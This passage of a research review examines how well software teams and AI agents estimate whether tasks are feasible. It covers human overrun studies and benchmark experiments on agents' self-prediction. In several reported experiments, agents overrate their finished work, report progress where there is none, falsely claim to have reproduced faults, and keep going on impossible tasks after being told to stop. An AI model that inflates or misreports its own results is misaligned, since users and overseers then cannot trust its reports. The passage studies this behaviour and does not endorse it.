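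McConnell replies that the cone represents the best accuracy a skilled estimator can achieve at each stage, and that a team that leaves its questions open gets a "cloud" of uncertainty that lasts until the end. Bossavit answers that a model revised this way no longer predicts anything. He is right about the cone's numbers, and nobody should use them to forecast a particular task. But Little's data and McConnell's reply both support the view that a project does not become more predictable just because people are working on it. *Reducing estimation uncertainty with continuous assessment* (2010) suggests that one reason is that teams do little to revise an estimate once they have made it. A harness could at least require an agent to make a new estimate after each probe.

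### Ordinary overruns and extreme ones

In 2003, Kjetil Moløkken and Magne Jørgensen reviewed surveys of software projects and found that 60–80% of projects took more effort or time than planned, with an average overrun of 30–40%. Torleif Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed research on time predictions more broadly in 2012 and found that people tend to underestimate large tasks and overestimate small ones.

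Adding a third to every estimate to cover an average overrun of 30–40% would help little if most of the excess came from a few projects. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compares estimated and actual costs for 4,677 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. The median project cost what its planners estimated, but the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate because a few cost vastly more. In the worst case, a small workflow project budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

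About 11% of the projects (495) cost more than twice their estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a power law fits this part of the data, which means that very large overruns become rarer only slowly. If X is the actual cost divided by the estimate, their fit gives

P(X > x, given X > 2) = (x/2)^−1.3.

Half of the projects that reach twice their estimate therefore end up exceeding 3.4 times, and half of those that reach ten times end up exceeding 17 times. Projects in the 11% average about 8.7 times their estimates. If the other 89% cost about what their planners expected, the 11% raise the overall average to 1.8 times the estimate.

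With a heavy tail like this one, the further a project is over budget, the more it probably still has to spend, whereas under a bell curve a project far over budget would probably be almost finished. An agent that has used twice the resources it expected should therefore treat this as a reason to stop and look for a blocker, and be wary of its sense that it is nearly done.

The exact shape of the tail is uncertain. Little found that a lognormal curve, which has a less extreme tail, fitted his 106 projects, while Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested and rejected that curve for their own data. Their sample probably makes projects look better than they are, because only 29 of the 367 firms they approached agreed to take part and the data include no abandoned projects. For an agent, though, the choice of curve matters less than the fact that a few tasks take many times more work than the rest.

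Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that dependencies between parts of a system explain the extremes. They simulated 5,000 projects with 300 components each. About half the components had no dependencies, most of the others had between one and five, one had 25, and one had 75. In each project, one random component overran, and the overrun spread at full strength to every component connected to it, directly or indirectly. The totals had a heavy tail similar to the real one. The simulation makes the explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the researchers chose the pattern of dependencies and assumed that overruns spread without weakening.

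Managers of software projects are advised to identify the components with the most dependencies at the outset and give them extra resources. An agent moving a website to a new server could apply this advice by checking that the server can run the site's database before converting forty pages.

A heavy tail also changes which information is useful. Suppose an agent gets 100 tasks, each worth 2.5 units of effort to the user, and expects each to take 1 unit. Ninety do take 1, but ten take 9, so the average is 1.8. If the agent finishes everything, the user gains 250 − 180 = 70. Telling the agent the true average makes no difference, because 1.8 is still less than 2.5 and it would start every task anyway. If each task were worth only 1.5, an agent that knew the true average would refuse all 100, including the ninety that were worth doing.

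Suppose the agent can run a check that costs 0.1 per task and catches eight of the ten expensive tasks without flagging any others. With tasks worth 2.5, skipping those eight saves 8 × 6.5 = 52, and the checks cost 10 in total, so the user's gain rises from 70 to 112. The check is valuable because it finds the tasks that cause most of the loss.

A spending limit would work about as well here. If the agent starts every task but drops any whose cost reaches 2, it gains 1.5 on each of ninety tasks and loses 2 on each of ten, for a net gain of 115. As with the staged attempt on the damaged file, the advantage can disappear if dropped tasks leave the user with repairs to make.

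### Overconfidence, anchors and the record of past tasks

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" in 1979 for the tendency to expect a task to go more smoothly than similar tasks have gone before. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average but took 55.5. Their average prediction for how long they would need if everything went as badly as possible was 48.6 days, which was also too short.

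Software professionals make a similar mistake when they give ranges. Jørgensen and colleagues asked them for a minimum and maximum effort, with 90% confidence that the actual effort would fall in between. It typically did so only 60–70% of the time. The professionals were more realistic when the researchers named a range and asked how likely the effort was to fall inside it. A user who wants to know about the worst case might therefore do better to ask "How likely is this to take more than twice as long?" than to ask for an upper limit.

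Estimates also drift towards any number the estimator has already heard, an effect called anchoring. Jorge Aranda and Steve Easterbrook (2005) gave participants the same description of a software project. Some also read a manager's guess that it would take two months, while others read a guess of twenty months. In both cases, the manager admitted to having no experience of estimating. The twenty-month group's average estimate was more than twice the two-month group's. Someone estimating a task of unknown difficulty risks starting from a client's hopeful deadline.

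Kahneman's usual remedy was to look at the record of similar tasks. He described a team that was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in about two years. He asked a colleague on the team, who had made the same optimistic estimate as everyone else, how similar groups had fared. The colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years, so the team learned this without a new investigation. The team carried on and took eight years.

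Reference-class forecasting turns this idea into a procedure. The planner picks a group of similar past projects, lists how far each went over its estimate, and adds enough to the new estimate to reduce the risk of an overrun to an acceptable level. Under guidance that Flyvbjerg helped write for the British government in 2004, rail planners add 40% to the estimated cost if they accept a 50% risk of an overrun, and 57% if they accept only a 20% risk.

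People do not use their record of past work well without help. In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked some students to recall how long past assignments had taken and then predict when they would finish the next one. Recall alone did little to reduce their optimism, which disappeared, on average, only when students also had to describe how their past experience applied to the current task. An agent with a log of earlier tasks in its context may likewise need an instruction to use it.

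The remedy is also weaker for IT projects than for railways. The median project in the data from Flyvbjerg and colleagues met its estimate, so a planner who accepts a 50% risk of overrun would add nothing to the budget. Reducing that risk to about 11% would require doubling the budget of every project, including the large majority that didn't need it. On its own, a record of past tasks can improve calibration but not discrimination, because it yields the same prediction for every task in the group. The planner also has to choose the group, which is hardest for a task unlike any before it. For agents, a record compiled with last year's model may badly understate what the current one can do.

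### Building something to find out

A team that wants to know more about a particular project can write a detailed specification or build a prototype, a rough version that people can try. Boehm, T. E. Gray and Thomas Seewaldt compared the two in an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in 1984. Seven student teams had ten weeks to build the same program, a tool for estimating software costs. Four had to write requirements and design specifications first. The other three had to demonstrate a working prototype by the halfway point.

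The spiral model, which Boehm published in 1988, combines the two methods. A team works in cycles, and in each one it sets its objectives, lists the alternatives, identifies the uncertainties that most threaten the project, and tries to resolve them with a prototype, a specification or both. It then builds and checks that cycle's product, plans the next cycle and reviews the results before going on. The team investigates more or less depending on how much risk is left, and once the main risks are gone, it builds the rest in the ordinary way.

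Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, repeated the experiment in Denmark with two student teams that used the spiral model. The table gives averages from both experiments, with quality rated from 0 to 10.

| | Specifying (4 teams) | Prototyping (3 teams) | Spiral model (2 teams) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hours of work | 584 | 325 | 743 |
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 | 4,786 |
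| Functionality | 6.1 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Robustness | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Ease of use | 3.3 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Ease of learning | 3.7 | 4.9 | 6.0 |

The prototyping teams used about 45% less effort than the specifying teams, and their programs had nearly the same total score. The prototyping teams' programs were easier to use but did less and crashed more.

Part of the saving may have come from a better sense of how much work each feature would take. *Specify First or Build First?*, Kwan and Berry's survey of the research, reports that a specifying team would welcome an idea for a new feature as "just another sentence in the spec", while a prototyping team would agree to add it only if there was time.

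The experiment is weaker evidence for prototyping than it looks from these numbers. Members of the prototyping teams had on average 18 months' experience with Pascal or the similar Modula-2, compared with 7 months for the specifying teams. The specifying teams also had two extra documents to write. Most of the program was user interface, which people can judge much better by trying it than by reading about it. The original experiment had no teams that simply started work, so it compared two kinds of investigation without testing whether investigating was worthwhile at all. All the teams also knew that the task was feasible.

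The spiral teams' high scores are even harder to interpret. These teams worked six years after the first paper appeared, had better computers, took fewer other courses at the same time and had helped to design the experiment. Mathiassen and colleagues also gave the ratings themselves. The teams' diaries are more informative. The students found that using the spiral model led them to write throwaway code to learn from, but they judged risks by intuition and never calculated them. New risks kept appearing as they dealt with the old ones, and sometimes they had to start a second spiral alongside the first.

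Programmers who use agile methods, which deliver software in short rounds, have a smaller version of the prototype called a spike. It is a brief experiment, with a preset time limit, that answers one technical question. For example, before promising a shop that its new website will support partial refunds, a programmer might spend two hours writing a short script that attempts one in the payment company's test system. The team normally throws the script away afterward. Of all these practices, a spike is the closest to a probe by an agent. The evidence for spikes is mainly programmers' experience. The experiments above are at best indirect evidence, because their prototypes took weeks.

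Records of larger projects give mixed support for investigating first. Kwan and Berry reproduce a chart of 25 NASA projects in which those that spent more on early study tended to overrun less. A project that spent 4% of its development cost on study could overrun by as much as 165%, and one that spent 23% by as little as 20%. But a later review by the National Academies lists several studies of NASA missions that found no discernible correlation between cost performance and the share of funds spent on preliminary design. The NASA chart may also exaggerate the link. If the study share is a percentage of the final cost, an overrun lowers it. For example, a $10 million study is 10% of the final cost if the project ends up costing $100 million, but 5% if it ends up costing $200 million.

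Two cases show what early work can change. A student at the University of Waterloo planned to spend two months of a ten-month project on requirements. Her supervisor, who was also her customer, had her spend almost five months on them and write eleven versions of the user manual. Programming and testing then went much faster than she had planned, and she finished on time. In the second case, a shortage of money twice delayed a control system for power plants, and the analysts used each delay to revise the requirements. They realized that a project based on the first version would have been a disaster, and by the third version they had switched from building the system to adapting existing software. The project kept to its budget but went live almost six months late. In both cases investigation improved the plan as well as the estimate, but nobody can say what would have happened without it.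 Earlier students' prototypes may also have helped the Waterloo project, because the customer had learned from them what he wanted.

Kwan and Berry found very few studies that compare investigating first with working things out along the way, which they attribute to the difficulty of running such studies. An experiment needs many repetitions, so researchers have to use small problems, usually with students. To test the methods on a real project, an organisation would have to pay for the same work twice, and even that would give only one comparison. Differences between programmers can also hide the effect of the method. In a 1965 experiment, one programmer was 28 times as effective as another with equal experience.

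### Developers' forecasts about AI tools

A person who decides whether to use an AI tool for a task is also making a forecast. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied the accuracy of such forecasts in a controlled trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

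The developers expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. After the study, they still believed that AI had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they used AI, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged the effect of using AI, even after many hours of using it. One likely reason is that a developer does each task only once and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Someone who commits to a plan without checking it has the same trouble learning from the outcome, because they never see how the alternative would have turned out.

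The tools in the trial date from early 2025 and were far weaker than today's. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that ten developers from the original study took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both ranges include no effect (from 38% less to 9% more, and from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30–50% of them held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without it. AI would probably have helped most on those tasks.

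The follow-up gives some sign that developers can judge where AI helps. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. So the forecasts may help developers choose between tasks even when the predicted savings are wrong.

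People now report much larger gains. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement. Today's tools may well deliver gains of this size. But given the 2025 trial, a user who wants to know whether an agent saves time on a kind of task should time some of those tasks rather than rely on an impression.

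### What may not carry over to agents

The student teams needed weeks to produce a prototype. An agent can copy a project, try a risky change and delete the copy within minutes, so it can often learn more by trying than by planning. This weakens the case for McConnell's long period of definition before any commitment, at least where the agent can undo its actions. Spending limits are also easier to apply to an agent, because a harness can stop a run without the risk to a career that a manager may face when cancelling a failing project.

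Testing a plan on a copy of a system may not reveal what would block it on the live one. An agent that tests a database change on a copy learns whether the commands work, but not whether it has permission to run them on the live system or what other programs will do when the data change. Some actions, such as emailing a customer, can't be tried on a copy. Attempts that take the agent little effort may also take up the user's time. The developers in METR's 2025 trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

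Ten copies of one model attempting a task at once are likely to overlook the same thing. Their failures are therefore weaker evidence that the task is infeasible than failures by ten different programmers would be, and ten confident estimates from them are hardly better than one.

Some causes of human error may not apply to an agent. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that IT budgets come out of negotiations within an organisation, and an agent has no department to negotiate for. But the user's deadline could still anchor its estimate. Components also depend on each other no matter who does the work, so the distribution of overruns probably still has a heavy tail.

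Testing agents also avoids much of the difficulty that kept the human evidence thin. A developer can give the same agent the same task a hundred times and require a feasibility check in half of the runs. If every run starts from the same state, the agent can't do better on later runs by remembering earlier ones.

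## Experiments on whether agents can predict their own success

The simplest experiment is to ask a model how likely it is to succeed at a task, then have it attempt the task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) used this method with 1,140 short Python problems that a model answers in a single reply. The models' hidden reasoning was turned off, because a model that reasons first may solve the problem before it gives an estimate. Every model tested, from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, overestimated its success rate. Most were still somewhat better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve and which they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to be better at making this distinction, but the other two families showed no such trend.

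Kaddour and colleagues gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a task requires changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. A second copy of each model estimated the first copy's chance of success before, during and after the work. Before the work, the second copy could read the project's files and history but could not run or change anything. During the work it saw the trace so far, and afterwards it saw the finished code change. The table gives the average estimate at each stage, with the AUROC in brackets.

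| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway through | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Afterwards, ordinary review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
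| Afterwards, told to find bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks gave at least a 70% chance of success, while only 11% of those for completed tasks gave less than a 30% chance. An agent acting on such estimates would seldom turn down tasks it could do, but would often start tasks it was going to fail.

All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work than in an ordinary review afterwards, even though the reviewer had more information. The differences are well within the margin of error. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Opus 4.5, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. With so few successes per model, the experiment can barely show that the early estimates are better than chance, let alone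 better than the late ones.

Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the agent started, the model estimated a 45% chance of success, because the agent might not know the setting's exact internal name without looking it up. After seeing the finished change, a reviewer judged the logic sound and estimated an 82% chance, but the change failed.

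Asking several models for an estimate did not help much either. Before the work began, all three models agreed on whether the attempt would succeed or fail for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

### Doubt during the work

In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, confidence fell during the run on 71% of tasks for GPT-5.2-Codex and 97% for Opus 4.5. It fell by about the same amount whether the run went on to succeed or fail, and the average estimates for the two groups stayed within five points of each other throughout. Opus 4.5 even lost slightly more confidence on the runs that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). A harness that stopped runs when the estimate dropped below 50% would therefore have ended eventual successes and failures at similar rates. Gemini 3 Pro is a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to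 0.64 by the halfway point.

Barkan and colleagues saw confidence move the other way. They gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of programming tasks, and asked them to re-estimate their chance of success after each tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their discrimination improved over the first few calls, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete. Discrimination then fell below its starting level as they slowly became confident about the tasks they would fail. Most of the OpenAI models improved modestly, but only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better at the end than after the first call. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

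The studies questioned the models differently, which may explain part of this disagreement. Barkan and colleagues had the agent judge its own work, while Kaddour and colleagues used a separate copy of the model and told it to look for signs of confusion. Developers have reason to be wary of reading much into a rise or fall in confidence unless they know how the prompt affects it.

Agents may predict their success better when they can see the results of their work. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on simulated household tasks in which an action sometimes failed or an object moved unexpectedly. The models' forecasts of the final outcome became more accurate as the work went on, although the models remained overconfident and often reported progress when nothing had changed. A programming agent usually cannot check its results as directly as an agent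 putting a key on a table, because it cannot see the tests that will decide whether it has succeeded.

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of programming agents, separates the difficulty of a task from the quality of one attempt. It analysed 147,002 recorded runs, many of them repeated attempts at the same task. Instead of asking the agents to predict their success, it trained statistical and neural models to predict it from the first part of a run. After 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the agent had already run tests in most runs in the largest collection and had edited code in a third. Yet the predictors were no better than chance at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task (AUROC about 0.50).

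Repeated attempts at one task usually ended the same way, so the early trace could still indicate how hard the task was. But Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a harness that stops a run for that reason is only filtering out difficult tasks, which it could have done before the run used its first 20,000 tokens. They also replayed the recorded runs under a spending limit. In 216 of 224 configurations, letting a run continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost than stopping it and starting afresh. The agents used open-weight models weaker than today's best, but the result gives developers good reason not to abandon a run over a vague loss of confidence. This reasoning doesn't apply to a specific blocker, which would also stop the next attempt.

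### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tested a reviewer that was told to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving an estimate, rather than just asked whether the finished change was correct. In one task, an agent tried and failed to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a small, sensible addition and put the chance of success at 85%. The bug-finding reviewer put it at 25% because it noticed that a later step would drop the identifier from the output.

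This prompt lowered the average estimate for all three models and improved their calibration. The reviewer may have found real faults and lowered its estimates mainly for the changes that fail. But it may also have lowered its estimates for all changes, which improves calibration when most changes fail but does not help anyone pick out the bad ones.

With the bug-finding prompt, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for changes that worked and 12 points for those that did not, and its AUROC did not improve. The statistical rescaling described earlier left a far smaller calibration error than the 0.30 that remained with this prompt. A bug-finding review also took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23, so for this model the extra spending had no benefit that rescaling could not have provided.

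For the other two models, the estimates fell more on failures than on successes, by 18 points versus 5 for Gemini 3 Pro and by 16 versus 8 for Opus 4.5. A useful review should produce this pattern, but neither difference is statistically significant. Before paying for such reviews, a developer could run the same comparison on a few hundred past tasks.

### Decisions with money at stake

Poor estimates matter only if agents act on them. Barkan and colleagues tested whether they do with a game that offered a model nine contracts, one at a time, each to solve a Python problem. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one lost $1. For each contract, the model estimated its probability of success and decided whether to accept. If it accepted, it learned the result before the next offer.

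The researchers built 512 such sequences from equal numbers of problems that all the original models had solved and problems that all of them had failed. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would therefore have earned nothing on average, while perfect foresight would have earned 50 cents per contract.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts and roughly broke even. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became choosier, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers and making money. It improved only by being stricter about which problems to accept, much as Agent B in the earlier example improved when its user raised the threshold. It did not get better at telling easy problems from hard ones. All the models remained overconfident. After a run of contracts in which half had been beyond them, they still predicted success more than half the time.

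Barkan and colleagues then asked whether the decisions made sense given the stated probabilities. A rational player should have a threshold, perhaps depending on its winnings so far, and accept every contract above it. At the threshold *p*, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where *w* is the player's winnings so far and *u* is the value it places on them. A player who cares only about average winnings has a threshold of 50%. A threshold of 70% would mean that losing a dollar matters 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as much as winning one.

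The models kept to such thresholds almost all the time, and the values inferred from their choices always rose with winnings, as they should. All the models were also risk-averse. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational and that the errors came from the models' estimates of their own success. If they are right, developers should work on those estimates first, because better advice about when to accept a risk would not correct the main error.

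The test of rationality was lenient, however, because the researchers chose the thresholds that best fitted each model's decisions. The models also gave the probability and the decision in the same reply, so either could have influenced the other. The researchers had told them to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which may account for some of the models' caution. An agent doing ordinary work may never estimate its chance of success unless its harness prompts it to.

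### Newer models

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to estimate their chance of completing tasks in a command-line terminal, given only the text of the task. They averaged five estimates per task and compared them with the success rate over up to 32 attempts, which measures the true probability better than a single run does. On a set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points. Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on a consumer device, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On a harder set, the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points because the models' estimates fell by less than their success rates.

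The small models sometimes correctly predicted that they were likely to fail. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B estimated its chance of success at 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 estimated 96% and succeeded 29 times. But on another task both models estimated 88%, and GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times while Qwen3.5-9B never did.

The shared 88% looks like a judgment of how hard the task is for AI systems in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) offers some support for this reading in tests of behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Leading models' predictions of their own behaviour matched smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own, and were not detectably more accurate than small models' predictions about themselves. If the same holds for success at tasks, a developer would learn more from a record of the tasks an agent has completed than from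 its predictions of its own success.

The newest models still overrate their work. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The agents could test their work on some cases but were scored on hidden ones. After each run, the researchers had the model forecast its score from the log. All fourteen models were too optimistic, by an average of 21 points out of 100, and their 80% intervals contained the true score in only 55% of runs.

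The models predicted that their work would score 5.5 points lower on unfamiliar cases, but the actual drop was about three times as large. In half of the runs, the agent mentioned the risk that its work would not carry over to such cases, yet the forecasts for those runs were just as inflated as the rest.

Their ranking was more useful. Picking the attempt with the highest forecast out of eight at the same task achieved 41% of the improvement possible with a perfect choice. This is compatible with the result of Srinivasan and colleagues, since a finished run's log contains far more evidence than its first 20,000 tokens.

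Recent models differ in whether they overrate or underrate their own work. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt programs from scratch and then rated the results. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores by 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated its scores. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its scores, typically by more than 10 points, so subtracting 20 points to correct for the bias seen in its predecessor, Opus 4.8, would have made its ratings less accurate.

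### What recalibration can correct

Recalibration uses past results to adjust an agent's stated probabilities. If an agent succeeded at only 35% of the tasks it gave a 70% chance of success, the harness treats its next 70% estimate as 35%. Recalibration requires a record of similar tasks and has to be redone when the model or the mix of tasks changes.

Perfectly correcting an agent's average estimate may still do little to improve its decisions about which tasks to start. In the earlier worked example, an attempt gains or loses 60, so it is worth making above a 50% chance of success. An agent with GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate of 35% that believes its average estimate of 70% starts every task and loses an average of 18 per task. After correction, it believes 35% and starts none. It avoids the losses but also turns down the 35 tasks in every hundred that it would have completed. If it could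 identify those tasks and attempt only them, it would gain an average of 21 per task across all hundred.

The agent's ability to rank tasks recovers very little of that. Suppose its estimates for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give an AUROC of 0.62, the model's figure before it starts work. About seven tasks in a hundred would then have a better than even chance of success, and the agent would complete four of them. That adds about 0.4 per task, out of a possible 21.

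None of this matters much when a failed attempt loses only 10, because 70% and 35% are both well above the 14% at which starting becomes worthwhile.

The results on terminal tasks show the same limit. Suvarna and colleagues report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on the easier set. Always predicting the model's average success rate of 72.8% would have scored 0.728 × 0.272, or about 0.20. Subtracting the 13 points of overconfidence from every estimate lowers the score by 0.13², to about 0.19. After this correction, GLM-5.2's estimates are hardly better than always predicting the average, and the two small models' estimates are no better.

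*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) is more favourable to agents' stated confidence, treating it as useful for ranking but too high to read as a probability. Where that holds, recalibration is well worth doing because it puts the threshold in the right place. Recalibration cannot help with a model like Gemini 3 Pro, whose estimates before starting work averaged 99%, leaving almost no differences to rank by.

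Training can improve the ranking itself. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating a confidence at each step that matched how the whole attempt turned out. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, the AUROC of this confidence rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Part of the gain came from the step number and output length, which predicted success better than the trained confidence did in two of the environments. Some of the gain remained after Hathidara removed their influence.

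In live runs the improvement was smaller, with AUROC in the first few steps rising by 0.05 to 0.10. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Recognising which tasks it will fail is the more useful ability when an agent is deciding whether to start.

### What reading first adds

A probe can also supply the missing information. The probe in the worked example has an AUROC of 0.85. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the copies that could read an entire project but not run it reached only 0.53 to 0.64. The researchers did not test copies that couldn't read the project, so we can't tell how much of this performance came from the files and how much from the task description.

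Other studies compare different amounts of evidence more directly. Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding the early trace to the task description modestly improved predictions of which tasks an agent would complete. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol forecast how long a task would take them, first from its text, then with documentation, and then with a sandbox to try things in. The added evidence did not make the forecasts more accurate, and Sol's, which already tended to be too long, became longer. Evidence may affect time estimates differently from estimates of success, however.

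Investigating a task first can be useful even when it doesn't improve the decision. In *Scrouting* (NS, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a small model explored a software project and wrote about a page of notes before one of four larger models attempted the repair. A program tried to choose the cheapest larger model that would succeed. The system solved 159 of 266 tasks at about a fifth of the cost per solved task of the best single model, which solved 158. But always sending the notes to the cheapest model worked just as well, so the saving came from the notes rather than from the program's choice of model.

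In a smaller test, NS and colleagues found that the explorer's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) helped predict which model would suffice, while its written notes did not. An agent may therefore pick up more about a task's difficulty than it puts into words. Most of the explorer's claims to have reproduced the fault were false, and the system had to run each claimed reproduction and remove those that failed before passing on the notes.

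The browser example suggests that inspection is better used to identify what the agent is missing than to produce a percentage. A user can do little with an estimate of "45%", but if the agent says "I may not know the exact name of this setting", the user can supply the name. A harness that prompts an agent for an estimate should also prompt it to list what would have to be true for the task to succeed, and let it check those conditions.

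### Why these tests say little about feasibility

Most of these experiments do not test whether an agent can recognise an impossible task. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Pro use problems that programmers have already solved, so a failure normally reflects the agent's capability. An agent can learn that it tends to fail at large changes to unfamiliar code without learning to recognise a missing tool or conflicting requirements.

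Some of the tasks may have been infeasible, but the scoring could not show it. The contract game used 193 problems that all the original models had failed. Anthropic has warned about tasks that no model ever passes, so a few of these problems may have had faulty tests. A model was right to decline such a contract whether the problem was too hard or the test was faulty, but a user would want to know which, to decide whether to find a better programmer or correct the test.

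The contract game was also the only one of these experiments in which a model could turn down a task based on its own estimate. But the model could only accept or decline; it could not first run a quick check or ask the customer what a correct solution had to do.

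## Experiments with tasks that cannot be done

To test whether an agent can recognise an infeasible task, researchers need tasks they know are infeasible. Most therefore take a task that somebody has already completed and make it impossible. They remove a tool, lock a folder, ask for records that never existed or add a requirement that contradicts another. They then have to check that there is no legitimate way left to complete the task, because otherwise an agent that carries on has done nothing wrong.

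### Removing the tools a task needs

Cheng and colleagues wrote a program, FeasiGen, that identifies which tools to remove. They ran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on existing test tasks, each with a fixed list of tools, and recorded which tools each model used when it succeeded. A tool used in every successful run is probably essential. If one model finds a customer by email and another finds the same customer by name, but both then use the payment tool, FeasiGen would remove only the payment tool. This method produced 1,036 infeasible tasks.

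Two people checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible. In eight of the other 15, the agent still had another tool that could do the job, such as a search engine in place of a dictionary.

Nine models then attempted the tasks. They were told to judge first whether the available tools were sufficient and, if not, to reply only with the word STOP and a short note of what was missing. They still carried on with between 23.5% (GPT-5.5) and 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the tasks, averaged over the four collections the tasks came from. Tasks wrongly labelled infeasible explain little of this. If the sample is typical, about 55 of the 1,036 tasks were feasible, but GPT-5.5 carried on with 223.

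The models used an average of 1,300 to 3,800 tokens when they stopped and 3,900 to 10,300 when they carried on, which is 2.3 to 5 times as many, depending on the model. Stopping saved few tokens in absolute terms because no run lasted more than ten turns. The savings would matter more for an agent that works for hours.

Larger models were not reliably better at stopping. The largest Llama 3.1 model carried on far more often than the next size down. Reasoning before answering lowered the rate of carrying on by 14.6 percentage points in each of two mid-sized Qwen models, but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% in the largest. With reasoning on, that model tended to suggest outside services the user could try when it should have stopped.

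Cheng and colleagues greatly reduced how often agents carried on with impossible tasks by dividing the work between two models. A planner broke the task down and listed the capabilities it required before an executor called any tool. The eight pairs they tested carried on with 2.6% to 19.6% of the tasks. Qwen3.5-122B carried on with 57.8% when working alone, but pairs that used it as the planner carried on with at most 4.1%. Changing the planner affected the result more than changing the executor.

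This is weaker evidence for investigating first than it seems, because the pairs attempted only infeasible tasks and a planner that rejected everything would have looked perfect. Cheng and colleagues give the pairs a combined score for feasible and infeasible tasks, but for the feasible tasks they used the executor's success rate when it worked alone, which assumes that the planner never rejects a feasible task. A developer copying this design should first test it on feasible tasks.

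### What the runs that carried on produced

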